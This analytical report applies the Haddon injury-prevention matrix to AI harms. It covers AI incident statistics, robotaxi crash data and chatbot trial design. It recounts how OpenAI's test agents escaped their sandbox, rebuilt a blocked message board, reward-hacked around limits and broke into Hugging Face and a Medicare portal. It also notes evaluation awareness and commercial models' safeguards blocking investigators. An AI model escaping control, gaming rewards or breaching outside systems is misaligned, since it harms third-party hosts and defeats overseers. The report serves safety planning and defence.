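Hugging Face's response shows that a host can respond well to a break-in while knowing little about the intruder. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the company said it did not know which model had powered the attack. It had already closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and reported the case to law enforcement. Four days later, OpenAI told the company that the attacker was probably a test that had gone wrong. Except for the police report, those measures were still the right ones.

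The two versions differ more on notification than the table suggests. In both, the host has to tell its customers about a break-in. But when a developer's own agents broke in, the developer can also use the agents' logs to warn the host, which criminals wouldn't do.

### Measures that failed or came late

OpenAI had countermeasures in most of the "unasked" cells. Several of them worked in a narrow sense but didn't stop the break-in.

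Training was the weakest. OpenAI's later review found that models had earned rewards in some tasks after going around the intended limits, and that this became more common during one of the training runs for the main model involved. The model was also trained for persistence. Agents were more likely to join the message board the longer the test let them work on a problem, so the table lists shorter runs.

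The agents were isolated, but their isolation depended heavily on a package service they all shared, so a failure there could affect every agent. OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to the ExploitGym agents, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 4 the agents' activity took the package service offline. OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing on July 7.

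The next day the agents were online again and had built a new message board by a different method. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. Road guardrails don't face this difficulty, because cars don't keep looking for gaps in them.

OpenAI also had strong safeguards that it didn't use in the July test. In preliminary experiments after the incident, it found that the instructions and controls in its commercial coding product could cut the models' tendency to break into systems outside their task to under 1% of the original level. In the layer formula, these safeguards have an effectiveness of about 99%, but they prevented nothing in the test because their uptake was zero.

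Even at full uptake, a 99% reduction could leave enough attackers for a break-in when a developer runs thousands of agents. It would cut 700 attackers to about seven, and OpenAI attributes the main chain of the Hugging Face break-in to a single instance of one model. The risk might fall further than this calculation suggests, because other agents helped that instance by sharing what they found, and fewer attackers would have meant less help.

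Switching the safeguards off made sense because a test that leaves them on can't measure what a model could do without them. But it left the sandbox as nearly the only protection. The case resembles that of drivers who trusted their anti-lock brakes and drove in worse conditions, because in both, people who trusted one protection gave up others.

Hugging Face's detection worked, but slowly. According to noze, several of its security tools picked up signs of the intruder, but nobody raised their priority or connected them in time. SANS's *SEC536*, a security course page, similarly says that each sign of the early probing was too weak on its own to trigger an escalation. It recommends decoy accounts and systems, because AI agents can't easily tell them from real ones and anyone who touches a decoy gives defenders a clear signal.

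According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours, over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

The warnings to the hosts came after both break-ins were over.

| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal (Australian dates) |
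|---|---|---|
| Agents get in | July 11 | June 19 |
| OpenAI has linked the break-in to its agents | July 20 | By August 12 |
| OpenAI tells the host | July 20 | September 10 |
| Days from break-in to warning | 9 | 83 |
| Public learns of the break-in | July 16 | September 24 |

On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its own data. It made the connection three days later, after a separate alarm about agents inside its own systems.

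The Medicare warning was delayed at several points. OpenAI found the incident only when it reviewed billions of old runs, which accounts for at most the first 54 days. It then took 29 days to write to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. It sent the email to an inbox for tips from the public, where the agency's staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials heard nine days after the email arrived.

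The flaw presumably stayed open from the June break-in until August, and other intruders could have used it during that time. Notification is a post-event measure for the June break-in, but it is also a pre-event measure for any later one, which makes the 29 days harder to excuse than the 54.

OpenAI is extending its monitoring of agents' written reasoning to more of its training and testing. It estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be right, but the estimate was made in hindsight and assumes that staff would have acted on the alert, though they didn't act on one in June. The more useful change may be a new rule that staff should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alarm is false. OpenAI is also working on shutting down tests automatically when nobody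 responds to an alarm.

### The lawsuit as a countermeasure

California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that it broke the state's unfair competition law and created a public nuisance (an interference with rights that a community shares). The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The warnings in May, June and early July give that claim some support, and OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

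*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports an OpenAI spokesperson's claim that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) gives this claim some support, reporting that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests over the summer. But an industry-wide problem doesn't show that OpenAI's own controls were adequate.

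Notification matters because a host that doesn't know about a break-in can't change its passwords. California alleges in its complaint that the company admitted to investigators that agents had escaped its control more than 80 times in tests, yet had told the public about only 27 of these cases. Not all of these incidents necessarily harmed outsiders. Fifteen states have separately demanded more openness, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

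The fines would probably not deter anyone. California asks for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, though a court might count differently. The state also asks for binding orders to change OpenAI's practices and for the surrender of related profits, which seem much more likely to affect the company's behavior.

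The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, in which investigators could run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. Like a crash investigation, this would help future hosts more than the current one, so it counts in two rows of the matrix, as a corrected model does.

### When a person directs the attack

The second version was still mostly a forecast in the summer. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that by November 24 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. Attackers were combining cheap open models, or access bought from illegal resellers, with software that security professionals had designed to test defenses.

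The NCSC says that none of the weaknesses in these attacks were new. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, so organizations that neglected basic security had less room for error. In the labs' tests over the summer, the models also usually got in by simple means, such as reusing exposed passwords.

The access rules in the "directed" cells therefore have two gaps. A criminal who downloads an open model has no account for a company to suspend, and one who buys access from a reseller is hidden behind someone else's account. The rules can still make attacks harder or deny attackers the best models, which matters if those models are much better at hacking. How much the rules reduce harm depends on how many attackers would switch to an open model.

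Safeguards in the vehicle column can also weaken measures in the host column. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the break-in with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator studying an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own computers. It doesn't consider this an argument against safeguards on commercial models, but it advises other organizations to have a capable model of their own ready before an emergency.

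Fixing flaws protects the host in both versions, but only after each organization installs the fix. Software makers are releasing fixes at a record rate. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month. Each fix an organization hasn't installed leaves a known flaw open, and the head of the NCSC warned in the same article that attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated flaws on a far larger scale. On December 1 the NCSC advised organizations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The advice followed a test in which two AI models completed the hardest hacking exercise that Britain's AI Security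 Institute had built.

Fast updates cannot stop attacks through flaws that a software maker does not know about, such as the several that OpenAI's agents used in the package service. Those attacks call for isolation and barriers between systems. Fast updates might have stopped the July 19 attack, in which the agents took over one of OpenAI's own machines through a flaw that was already public.

### What the road record would predict

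Evidence from road safety favors passive measures. For break-ins, these would include automatic updates, accounts with little access, internal barriers, and network controls that the agents can't change. Alarms are active measures, because a person has to read them, believe them and respond. If the same pattern holds for break-ins, automatic shutdown should work better than paging an engineer, and the June alarm is consistent with this.

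It would also predict large gains from limiting the damage once an intruder is inside. Crashworthiness accounted for over 90% of the lives that vehicle technology saved, and the equivalent here is a system in which one stolen account gives access to only one part. At Hugging Face, an account with properly limited access might have confined the intruder to a few machines. This limit would have worked equally well against a test agent or a criminal, just as a seat belt works whatever caused the crash.

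Security fixes, like seat belts, only help when people use them, and belts saved far more lives once laws got people to wear them. If the comparison holds, raising the share of organizations that install existing fixes would help more quickly than finding the next thousand flaws. It may not hold fully, because installing a fix takes more effort than fastening a belt and can break other software.

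The value of a fast response is harder to predict from road safety. Trauma centers lowered deaths among severely injured patients, but ambulances and surgeons arrive after the crash, while a fast response to a break-in that lasts days can shorten the break-in itself. Cutting the agents off at Hugging Face on the evening of July 11 would probably have prevented most of what followed, because they gained administrator access across its systems that night and the next morning. The road record may therefore understate the value of speed against long break-ins. The same speed would not have helped with the Medicare break-in, which was apparently over within about an hour.

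There is little evidence to test these predictions. One developer's agents carried out both unasked break-ins, and neither caused much measured damage. The accounts of the two incidents don't compare the victims with similar organizations that had faster updates, better-limited accounts or quicker responders. OpenAI's estimates of what its safeguards would have done come from its own reruns and reviews after the event. The NCSC gives neither the number of attacks behind its "marked rise" nor the number that succeeded.

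A good test would look like the trauma-center study. It would follow organizations that suffered similar attacks, compare those that installed fixes within hours with those that took weeks, and adjust for other differences between careful and less careful organizations. Losses of data, money and working time would still be harder to count than deaths.

### Where to start

The best first measure depends partly on who is choosing. For example, suppose that organizations in one country would suffer 100 successful break-ins a year, 10 by developers' own agents and 90 by people directing AI.

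If better isolation stops 90% of the 10 unasked break-ins, it prevents 9. If a third of the 90 directed break-ins use commercial models and access rules stop half of those, the rules prevent 15, or fewer if some attackers switch to open models. Hardening the hosts applies to all 100 break-ins. If every organization adopts it and it stops half of them, it prevents 50.

But full adoption is unlikely, and if only a fifth of organizations harden their systems, the figure falls from 50 to 10, about the same as for isolation. One developer can reduce the risk to every potential victim at once by improving its isolation, whereas hardening requires decisions by thousands of organizations, many of them small and without security staff. A break-in by a developer's agents could also be much worse than an average criminal one if thousands of agents cooperate, and a count of break-ins would not reflect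 this.

A developer should therefore start with the vehicle columns. For OpenAI this means independent layers of isolation, few permissions, and a test that stops by default when an alarm goes unanswered. A developer should also ask Haddon's first question, whether a hazard has to exist. Measuring a model's hacking ability without safeguards is worthwhile, but that doesn't mean a developer needs to give tens of thousands of persistent agents a test in which up to 22% of the tasks may be impossible. OpenAI shut down the main model's whole family by July 23, apart from one version it found later, and stopped training the model two days after that.

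A hospital or government agency can't do any of this, and should start with the shared cells in the host column. Installing fixes automatically, limiting what each account can reach and having someone on call at weekends would help in both versions, so it doesn't need to predict which will reach it first. It should also check that a warning from outside reaches a person quickly, which costs very little. In the Medicare case, the email waited almost 36 hours in an inbox that staff checked once a day.

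Legislators have a harder choice because the shared measures are the broadest but leave the work to the victims. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that "tech on the cheap" has left British organizations exposed, and for many of them the criticism is fair. Haddon, who resisted carmakers' emphasis on drivers' duties, would have been wary of relying on those measures alone. Services Australia had even less say over OpenAI's agent than a driver has over the design of a car. Legislators could require hosts to meet basic standards and also make developers pay for the break-ins their agents cause. This would give developers, who are best able to prevent break-ins that nobody asked for, a reason to do so.

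## Measuring whether a countermeasure worked

Road-safety researchers can usually tell whether a change to vehicles reduced harm, because they have good records and because old and new cars share the road. AI researchers mostly lack both advantages, although automated cars are a partial exception.

### What made the road findings possible

NHTSA has kept a census of fatal crashes since 1975. It covers every crash on a US public road that kills someone within 30 days, and it describes the vehicles, the people and the type of collision in a standard form. Deaths are a good thing to count because very few go missing. Around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes never reach the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety.)

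Researchers also need a measure of exposure, which for roads is miles driven. The Federal Highway Administration estimates mileage by type of road and urban area, so an analyst can tell whether roads have become more dangerous or just busier.

NHTSA compares cars built just before and just after a feature was added. This works because both versions stay on the road for years, in the same weather and with the same policing and hospitals, so the feature is the most likely reason for a difference in their death rates.

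Analysts seldom know how many miles each version of a car has covered, so they often use a type of crash that the feature can't affect as a stand-in for mileage. In an invented example, the older version of a car has 200 deaths in skids and 100 in crashes where another driver hit it while it was standing still. The newer version, which has stability control, has 60 and 50. Skid deaths fell by 70%, but partly because there are fewer of the newer cars on the road. The ratio of skid deaths to standing-still deaths fell from 2.0 to 1.2, so the estimated effectiveness is 40%. Kahane's totals depend on estimates of this general kind.

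When a company updates a chatbot's model for everyone at once, no users remain on the old version to serve as a control group.

### Why incident counts mislead

The AI Incident Database, which relies mostly on news reports, is the closest thing AI has to a crash census. It held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. The OECD runs a similar monitor. Volunteers and small teams can't classify every report by hand, so *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to do it. Spot checks suggested that about 20% of the tool's severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two points.

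Better classification wouldn't solve the main problem, which is that a count combines several quantities:

reported incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms that get into the record

If use of a chatbot triples in a year, each use becomes half as harmful, and journalists become twice as likely to report a case, reported incidents will triple (3 × 0.5 × 2) even though each use is safer. Reporting delays also distort the count. Incidents involving automated cars reached the database an average of 170 days after they happened, so counts for recent months are too low. A planner who recently introduced a countermeasure could easily mistake the low count for success.

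In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how many US conversations about suicide or self-harm involved a chatbot encouraging it or failing to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but the estimated number of harmful conversations in those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries about general problems. One of these concerned OpenAI's own statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, so the company's openness made the record look thousands of times worse.

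They then estimated use and harm from other sources, mainly OpenAI's published figures.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Of these, conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% |

The number of harmful conversations rose by two-thirds while their share of all conversations fell by 44%. Mengesha and colleagues call this trajectory "mitigating" and give that label a 59% probability after allowing for uncertainty in the estimates.

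The estimate is weaker than the table makes it look. It assumes that 0.15% of users of every chatbot have such conversations each week, then multiplies the result by the share of undesirable replies in OpenAI's tests. Dividing harm by use therefore just gives back OpenAI's test result. Those tests also used deliberately difficult conversations, so 4 million is probably much too high. The calculation would mean more if other companies published their own figures, but Google, for example, had released none for Gemini by May 2026.

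Company data also leave out everyone who doesn't use the product. Parikh and colleagues compare this to studying the effects of smoking using only data from people who buy cigarettes.

### Six phases and a test

Public-health agencies have long worked with late and incomplete case counts. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments often acted on a judgment about which phase an outbreak had reached. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, ICML 2026) proposes doing the same for AI. Its phases describe how common a type of harm is over months or years, so they are unrelated to Haddon's three phases of a single event.

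| Phase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, though some may have happened |
| Rare occurrence | Occasional incidents, at a low rate for the amount of use |
| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use, without effective controls |
| Endemic and unmitigated | A steady, high rate that controls haven't reduced |
| Endemic and mitigated | Incidents continue, but at a lower rate and with less severe harm |
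| Rare and mitigated | Few incidents, mostly minor, with controls that work |

The method corrects the counts for delay, use and press attention as far as the data allow, then assigns a phase according to the level of risk and its trend. The method can be checked on automated cars, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues assigned a phase to each of 85 months twice, once from the AI Incident Database and once from the state's collision reports.

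The two sources agreed in 13 months, or 15.3%. Some of that agreement is luck, just as two people tossing coins will match half the time. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that removes the luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Here, chance alone would have produced about eight matching months.

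The biggest reason for the mismatch is that the database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, while the state received at least one collision report every month. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, but the state had as many as 22 collisions. Correcting for a delay of up to six months didn't reduce the mismatch.

The test was somewhat unfair to the database because the two sources cover such different events that they would disagree even if both were accurate. The database includes crashes of Teslas that a human was supposed to be supervising, and some of its incidents happened outside California. The state's reports include scrapes too minor for press coverage. The phases for the state reports also come from the same automatic rules, so they aren't an independent expert judgment. The dates given for the comparison, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74 months,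 so the exact figures may need correcting. Still, press-based counts alone aren't enough to decide whether a countermeasure for automated cars is working.

Between late 2020 and late 2024, the number of incidents stayed flat while the rate per million miles fell slightly, but the decline could have been due to chance (p = 0.27).

Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts have to interpret the data. They read the incident reports themselves and identified three points where the risk changed: Waymo's first California incident in 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after an accident in 2023. This is sensible, but they already knew the history, and a panel judging a new harm as it unfolds would have a much harder job.

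Their second domain was deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. The database had 296 deepfake incidents between March 2017 and September 2025. Nobody knows how many people make deepfakes, so the researchers estimated use from the number of GitHub users who had bookmarked eight deepfake programs. They found a single lasting increase in risk, in March 2022, after which risk stayed above its earlier level for 43 months.

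The six-phase rules labeled the later period "endemic and mitigated". The researchers changed this to "unmitigated" because no outside measure had been shown to reduce the risk substantially. The change may well be correct, but the new label is based on a judgment about countermeasures, so it can't be evidence of whether they worked.

One study found that risk dropped after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020 but not after later government efforts such as the EU AI Act. The researchers infer that measures work when they reach a platform that controls distribution. This is plausible, but the study's database had too few deepfake incidents in 2020 for a before-and-after comparison to show much.

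### Automated cars

Waymo, a robotaxi company, publishes its mileage as well as its crashes. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo calculates that they were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82% fewer, or about 180 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020.

To get the human figure, Waymo used police-reported crashes and estimated mileage from the places where it operates. It left out freeways and gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Local data matter because the human rate was 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo also raised the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%, so the correction increases the estimated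 reduction but doesn't account for most of it.

Waymo benefits from a favorable comparison, and it chose the method. However, its crash reports are public, and anyone can download the data behind its figures. The human drivers in the comparison include drunk drivers and people in old cars. That is fair for measuring how Waymo's cars affect safety on today's roads, but it doesn't show that they drive better than a sober person in a new car. Waymo also cites a study by the insurer Swiss Re, in which Waymo took part, that compared its cars with human-driven cars from recent model years. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims.

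The mileage is still too small to draw conclusions about deaths. At the 2025 US average of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance.

Independent researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reached a similar conclusion with less data in *Rise of the machines*, a study for IIHS. They handled unreported crashes differently, leaving the human figures unadjusted and reading each report on the automated cars to judge whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They started with 1,692 federal records from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and events that weren't real crashes on public roads, which left 736. Only 22% of those seemed serious enough to report.

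Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, though the sample was small. Teoh and colleagues relied on Waymo for the mileage data. They warn that reading every report by hand won't be practical as fleets grow.

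Other companies don't publish comparable mileage. Teoh and colleagues judged 50 of Cruise's crashes to be police-reportable, but they didn't know how far its cars had driven, so they couldn't say whether 50 was a lot.

Events in November 2026 exposed another limit. On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a California freeway. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, calling them an "imminent hazard", and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere. It was the second such pause of the year (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

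By the end of the month Waymo had also issued two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One was for cars that didn't stay stopped when police signaled them to, which Waymo had already fixed with a software update. The other concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no permanent fix for that problem, so it took the cars off freeways. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), the recall documents list 11 closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 9, none of which caused a collision or an injury.

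This is consistent with the 82% figure, which covers only surface streets. But the eleven near misses don't count toward an injury rate, even though a car driving among construction workers could kill several people at once. A regulator who waited for the injury rate to rise would act too late. Evaluators therefore need to count near misses too, especially for rare, severe harms.

Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher quoted by Sataua, adds that Waymo's software keeps changing, so the record partly describes versions no longer in use. Waymo pools its versions because splitting the mileage by version would leave too few crashes to compare. The company can reasonably point out that most of the miles are recent, but pooling can hide an update that made the cars worse.

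### What companies have to report

The table below lists the main reporting duties. Most of the information on general AI laws comes from Mengesha and colleagues, who described the laws as of May 2026.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Includes amount of use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems; providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | No |
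| California's frontier-AI law (SB 53) | A few developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A few developers of the most advanced models | Much the same as in California | No |
| NHTSA's standing order | Companies operating automated cars | Crashes | No |
| California's rules for testing automated cars | Companies testing on public roads | Collisions and annual mileage | Yes |

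Mengesha and colleagues found no general federal duty to report AI incidents in the United States. NHTSA's order is federal but covers only vehicles, and according to IIHS, the order was designed mainly to find defects and enforce recalls. Reports under the EU and frontier-AI laws go to officials, who don't have to publish them.

These rules would miss most of the harms in the chatbot matrix. One teenager's death isn't catastrophic in the sense used in the frontier-AI laws, so it would probably never be reported under them. The rules fit the break-ins by OpenAI's agents much better, since California's law covers loss of control. But without knowing how many tests the company ran, we can't tell whether more than 80 loss-of-control incidents is many or few.

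The EU also requires some companies to monitor their systems after release, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify how to analyze the results. A chatbot equivalent of California's mileage rule would be cheap compared with most safety measures. Each quarter, companies could report how many users they had, by age group and model version, and how many conversations showed signs of risk. Regulators would also need to set a common definition of "signs of risk", because otherwise a company with a more sensitive detector would look more dangerous than one with a poor detector.

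### A trial of one chatbot measure

A company can create its own control group by introducing a measure in stages. For the detection layer from the earlier scoring exercise, the company could randomly divide accounts into four groups and switch the layer on for one more group every two weeks.

| Weeks | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Off | Off | Off | Off |
| 3–4 | On | Off | Off | Off |
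| 5–6 | On | On | Off | Off |
| 7–8 | On | On | On | Off |
| 9–10 | On | On | On | On |

Every user eventually gets the layer, which makes the trial easier to justify than one that withholds it from some users indefinitely. The first two weeks show whether the groups were similar at the start. The main evidence comes from weeks 3 to 8, when the company can compare users with and without the layer over the same two weeks. If the company updates its model in week 5, the update reaches all four groups, so it won't look like an effect of the layer.

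Clinicians who don't know which group a conversation came from would judge whether the replies were harmful. They should judge every conversation from the first sign of risk, including those the user abandons, because otherwise a layer that drives distressed people away could appear to improve the replies.

The number of conversations needed depends on how common harmful replies are and how much the layer helps. For a simple comparison of two equal groups, the standard formula is:

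conversations per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share of conversations with a harmful reply without the layer, and p₂ is the share with it. The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Suppose p₁ is 9%, the share of difficult conversations in which GPT-5 fell short of OpenAI's guidelines. The layer prevented 69% of improper replies in simulations, but a cautious planner might assume 30% in real use, which gives a p₂ of 6.3%. The formula then requires about 1,520 conversations per group, or 3,040 in total. The staggered design needs about 3,650 because the groups are unequal in size in some weeks.

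Clinicians would have to read nearly 19,000 conversations to find 3,650 real ones with the hypothetical detector described earlier. For every 15 people at risk, that detector finds 12 and flags 50 others by mistake. At ten minutes per conversation, the reading would take about 3,100 hours. To find enough conversations within the six weeks that supply the main evidence, the trial would need about 500,000 weekly users, roughly one in 1,600 of ChatGPT's users in late 2025. The true numbers would be somewhat higher, because clinicians disagree with each other and the same person may appear more than once. The detector must also be separate from the layer being tested, or the sample would leave out the conversations that layer misses.

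This trial would measure replies, but it wouldn't show whether fewer people were hurt. Suppose that 2% of users at risk attempt suicide within three months and that better replies prevent a tenth of those attempts (both figures are invented). A simple two-group trial would then need about 73,000 users at risk in each group. Finding them all in one week with the same detector would take about 61 million weekly users per group. A very large company has enough users, but it can't see hospital records, and people who agree to share theirs may differ from those who don't.

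Carmakers have a similar problem and solve it with crash tests, which measure what happens to a dummy. Schumacher and colleagues later found that vehicles with good ratings had fewer deaths, so the tests are a reasonable substitute for counting deaths. Nobody has yet checked whether ratings of chatbot replies predict harm in the same way.

State laws may provide some evidence on actual harm. Parikh and colleagues suggest using policy changes as natural experiments, much as economists used the different starting dates of seat-belt laws. New York's ban on unsafe companion features begins in January 2027 and most of Adam's Law takes effect in July 2027, so researchers could compare trends in teenagers' emergency visits for self-harm in those states with trends elsewhere. The comparison will fail if companies make the same changes nationwide, which is often simpler for them than running separate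 versions.

A staggered trial could also test a measure against break-ins. A government could offer organizations a free service that installs security fixes automatically, and choose at random who gets it first. Assuming that 5% of organizations suffer a break-in each year and the service prevents 30% of those, the trial would need about 2,800 organizations per group for a year. If only a fifth of those offered the service use it, the average reduction falls to 6% and the trial would need about 80,000 per group. It would also need to detect break-ins equally well in both groups, because a service that helps organizations notice intruders would otherwise appear to cause more break-ins.

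## Where the matrix misleads

Haddon designed the matrix for injuries like those from car crashes, which are sudden, usually accidental, and often treatable. Some AI harms lack one or more of these traits, so a matrix for them can look complete and still mislead planners.

### Opponents who adapt

Ice doesn't move to another road when a city salts one, but computer intruders look for another way in when one is blocked. AI agents can also work around safeguards. In the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents built a second message board after the company had closed off the first. Drivers also react to safety measures, as the idea of risk compensation predicts, but they aren't trying to crash.

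This is hard to see in a finished table because each measure sits in its own cell and seems to contribute a fixed benefit. Suppose an intruder has three ways into a hospital's network, with the invented success rates below.

| | Exposed passwords | Software without fixes | Tricking staff | Intruder who picks at random | Intruder who picks the best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30% | 20% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
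| After removing exposed passwords | 5% | 20% | 10% | 12% | 20% |
| After also training staff perfectly | 5% | 20% | 0% | 8% | 20% |

In road safety, a padded dashboard saves some people even if the measures in neighboring cells of the matrix are weak. Perfect staff training, by contrast, does nothing to stop an intruder who knows the network and can choose a weaker way in, though it helps against one who picks a way in at random. Real attackers fall somewhere in between because they know only part of the system.

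Effectiveness figures also go out of date. A seat belt protects a driver about as well today as it did in 1985, but a filter may stop far fewer attacks once people learn which wording gets past it. Safety testing has a similar weakness if a model can tell that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved better in emissions tests than on the road, but only because engineers had programmed them to. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's Claude models, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

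Planners have still used the matrix for deliberate violence. Runyan's 1998 paper includes one for school violence, where the event was hard to define. It could be the moment a teenager takes a gun out of a backpack, points it at a crowd, fires it or hits someone. As in the chatbot case, the choice determines which row each measure goes in.

The Institute of Medicine's *Preparing for the Psychological Consequences of Terrorism* (2003) replaced the matrix's host column with "affected individuals and populations" and put the terrorist and the weapon in one column. It also divided each cell into biological, psychological and sociocultural measures. But the committee set the terrorist's column aside and referred readers to other reports on what terrorists value.

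*The Application of the Haddon Matrix to Public Health Readiness and Response* (Barnett, Balicer and colleagues, 2005) contains one matrix for an outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, and another for a dirty bomb, an ordinary explosive packed with radioactive material. Both list factors that affect the outcome, including the weather, with an asterisk beside those a health department might change. The dirty bomb matrix has an asterisk beside the security of places that store radioactive material, but not beside the terrorist's intent or access to materials, which appear in the host column, an odd place for an attacker.

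Barnett and colleagues take this approach because they think trying to anticipate every possible attack would be "staggering and impractical". They prefer measures that help in many emergencies, and found that the outbreak and the bomb both required good public communication, mental health support, surveillance and spare capacity. These measures resemble those in the host column of the break-in matrix, which work against any intruder.

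Plans for medical care under attack come closer to accounting for an opponent who reacts. In *Applying the Haddon Matrix to Frontline Care Preparedness and Response*, experts listed 148 elements for running a trauma station near a front line and planned for having to move it several times. *Using the Haddon matrix to explore medical response strategies* applies the matrix to terrorist bombings of subways and also focuses on treating the injured.

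The usual solution has been to leave the attacker's choices to someone else and concentrate on protection and rescue. That makes sense for a health department, which can't redesign a terrorist or a virus. The agent column has no asterisk in either of Barnett and colleagues' two matrices. An AI developer is in a better position when the adversary is its own system, because it can retrain the system, take away its permissions or shut it down. The evidence for the adapted tables is also thin. Barnett and colleagues worked from invented scenarios, and the Institute of Medicine acknowledged that it lacked evidence that many of its proposed measures work.

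The damaging agent still matters when someone intends harm. Klein's *Beyond Intent* describes a study of school shootings in which a death was more likely when the shooter used a higher-caliber gun, such as a .45 rather than a .22, even after the researchers controlled for the shooter's background and motive. Shooters who choose a powerful gun may differ in ways the study didn't measure, but the result suggests that reducing the energy can limit even intentional harm. For an AI agent, limiting what any one account can reach should have a similar effect.

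A planner can adapt the matrix by writing next to each entry what an attacker would try next, then paying someone to try it. A mitigation that only diverts the attacker to an easier route should count for little until someone closes that route too.

### Events that leave nobody to respond

Some people fear that an advanced AI system could permanently escape human control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) separates catastrophic risks, such as several million deaths, from the smaller group of existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. After an existential catastrophe, there might be no hospital, court or regulator left to act, leaving the post-event row empty.

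A planner may not notice when the post-event row is unusable, because it rarely looks empty. Planners can easily copy in "investigate the cause", "retrain the model" and "compensate the victims" from another table, but these measures only work if somebody still has the power to carry them out. Suppose the measures in each row independently stop half of the harm that reaches them. Three rows leave 12.5% of the harm, but two leave 25%. To get back to 12.5% while one remaining row still stops half, the other would have to stop three-quarters of the harm that reaches it.

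Crash investigators made cars safer by studying past crashes, but nobody could study an event like this afterward. Planners would have to learn from near misses and smaller failures.

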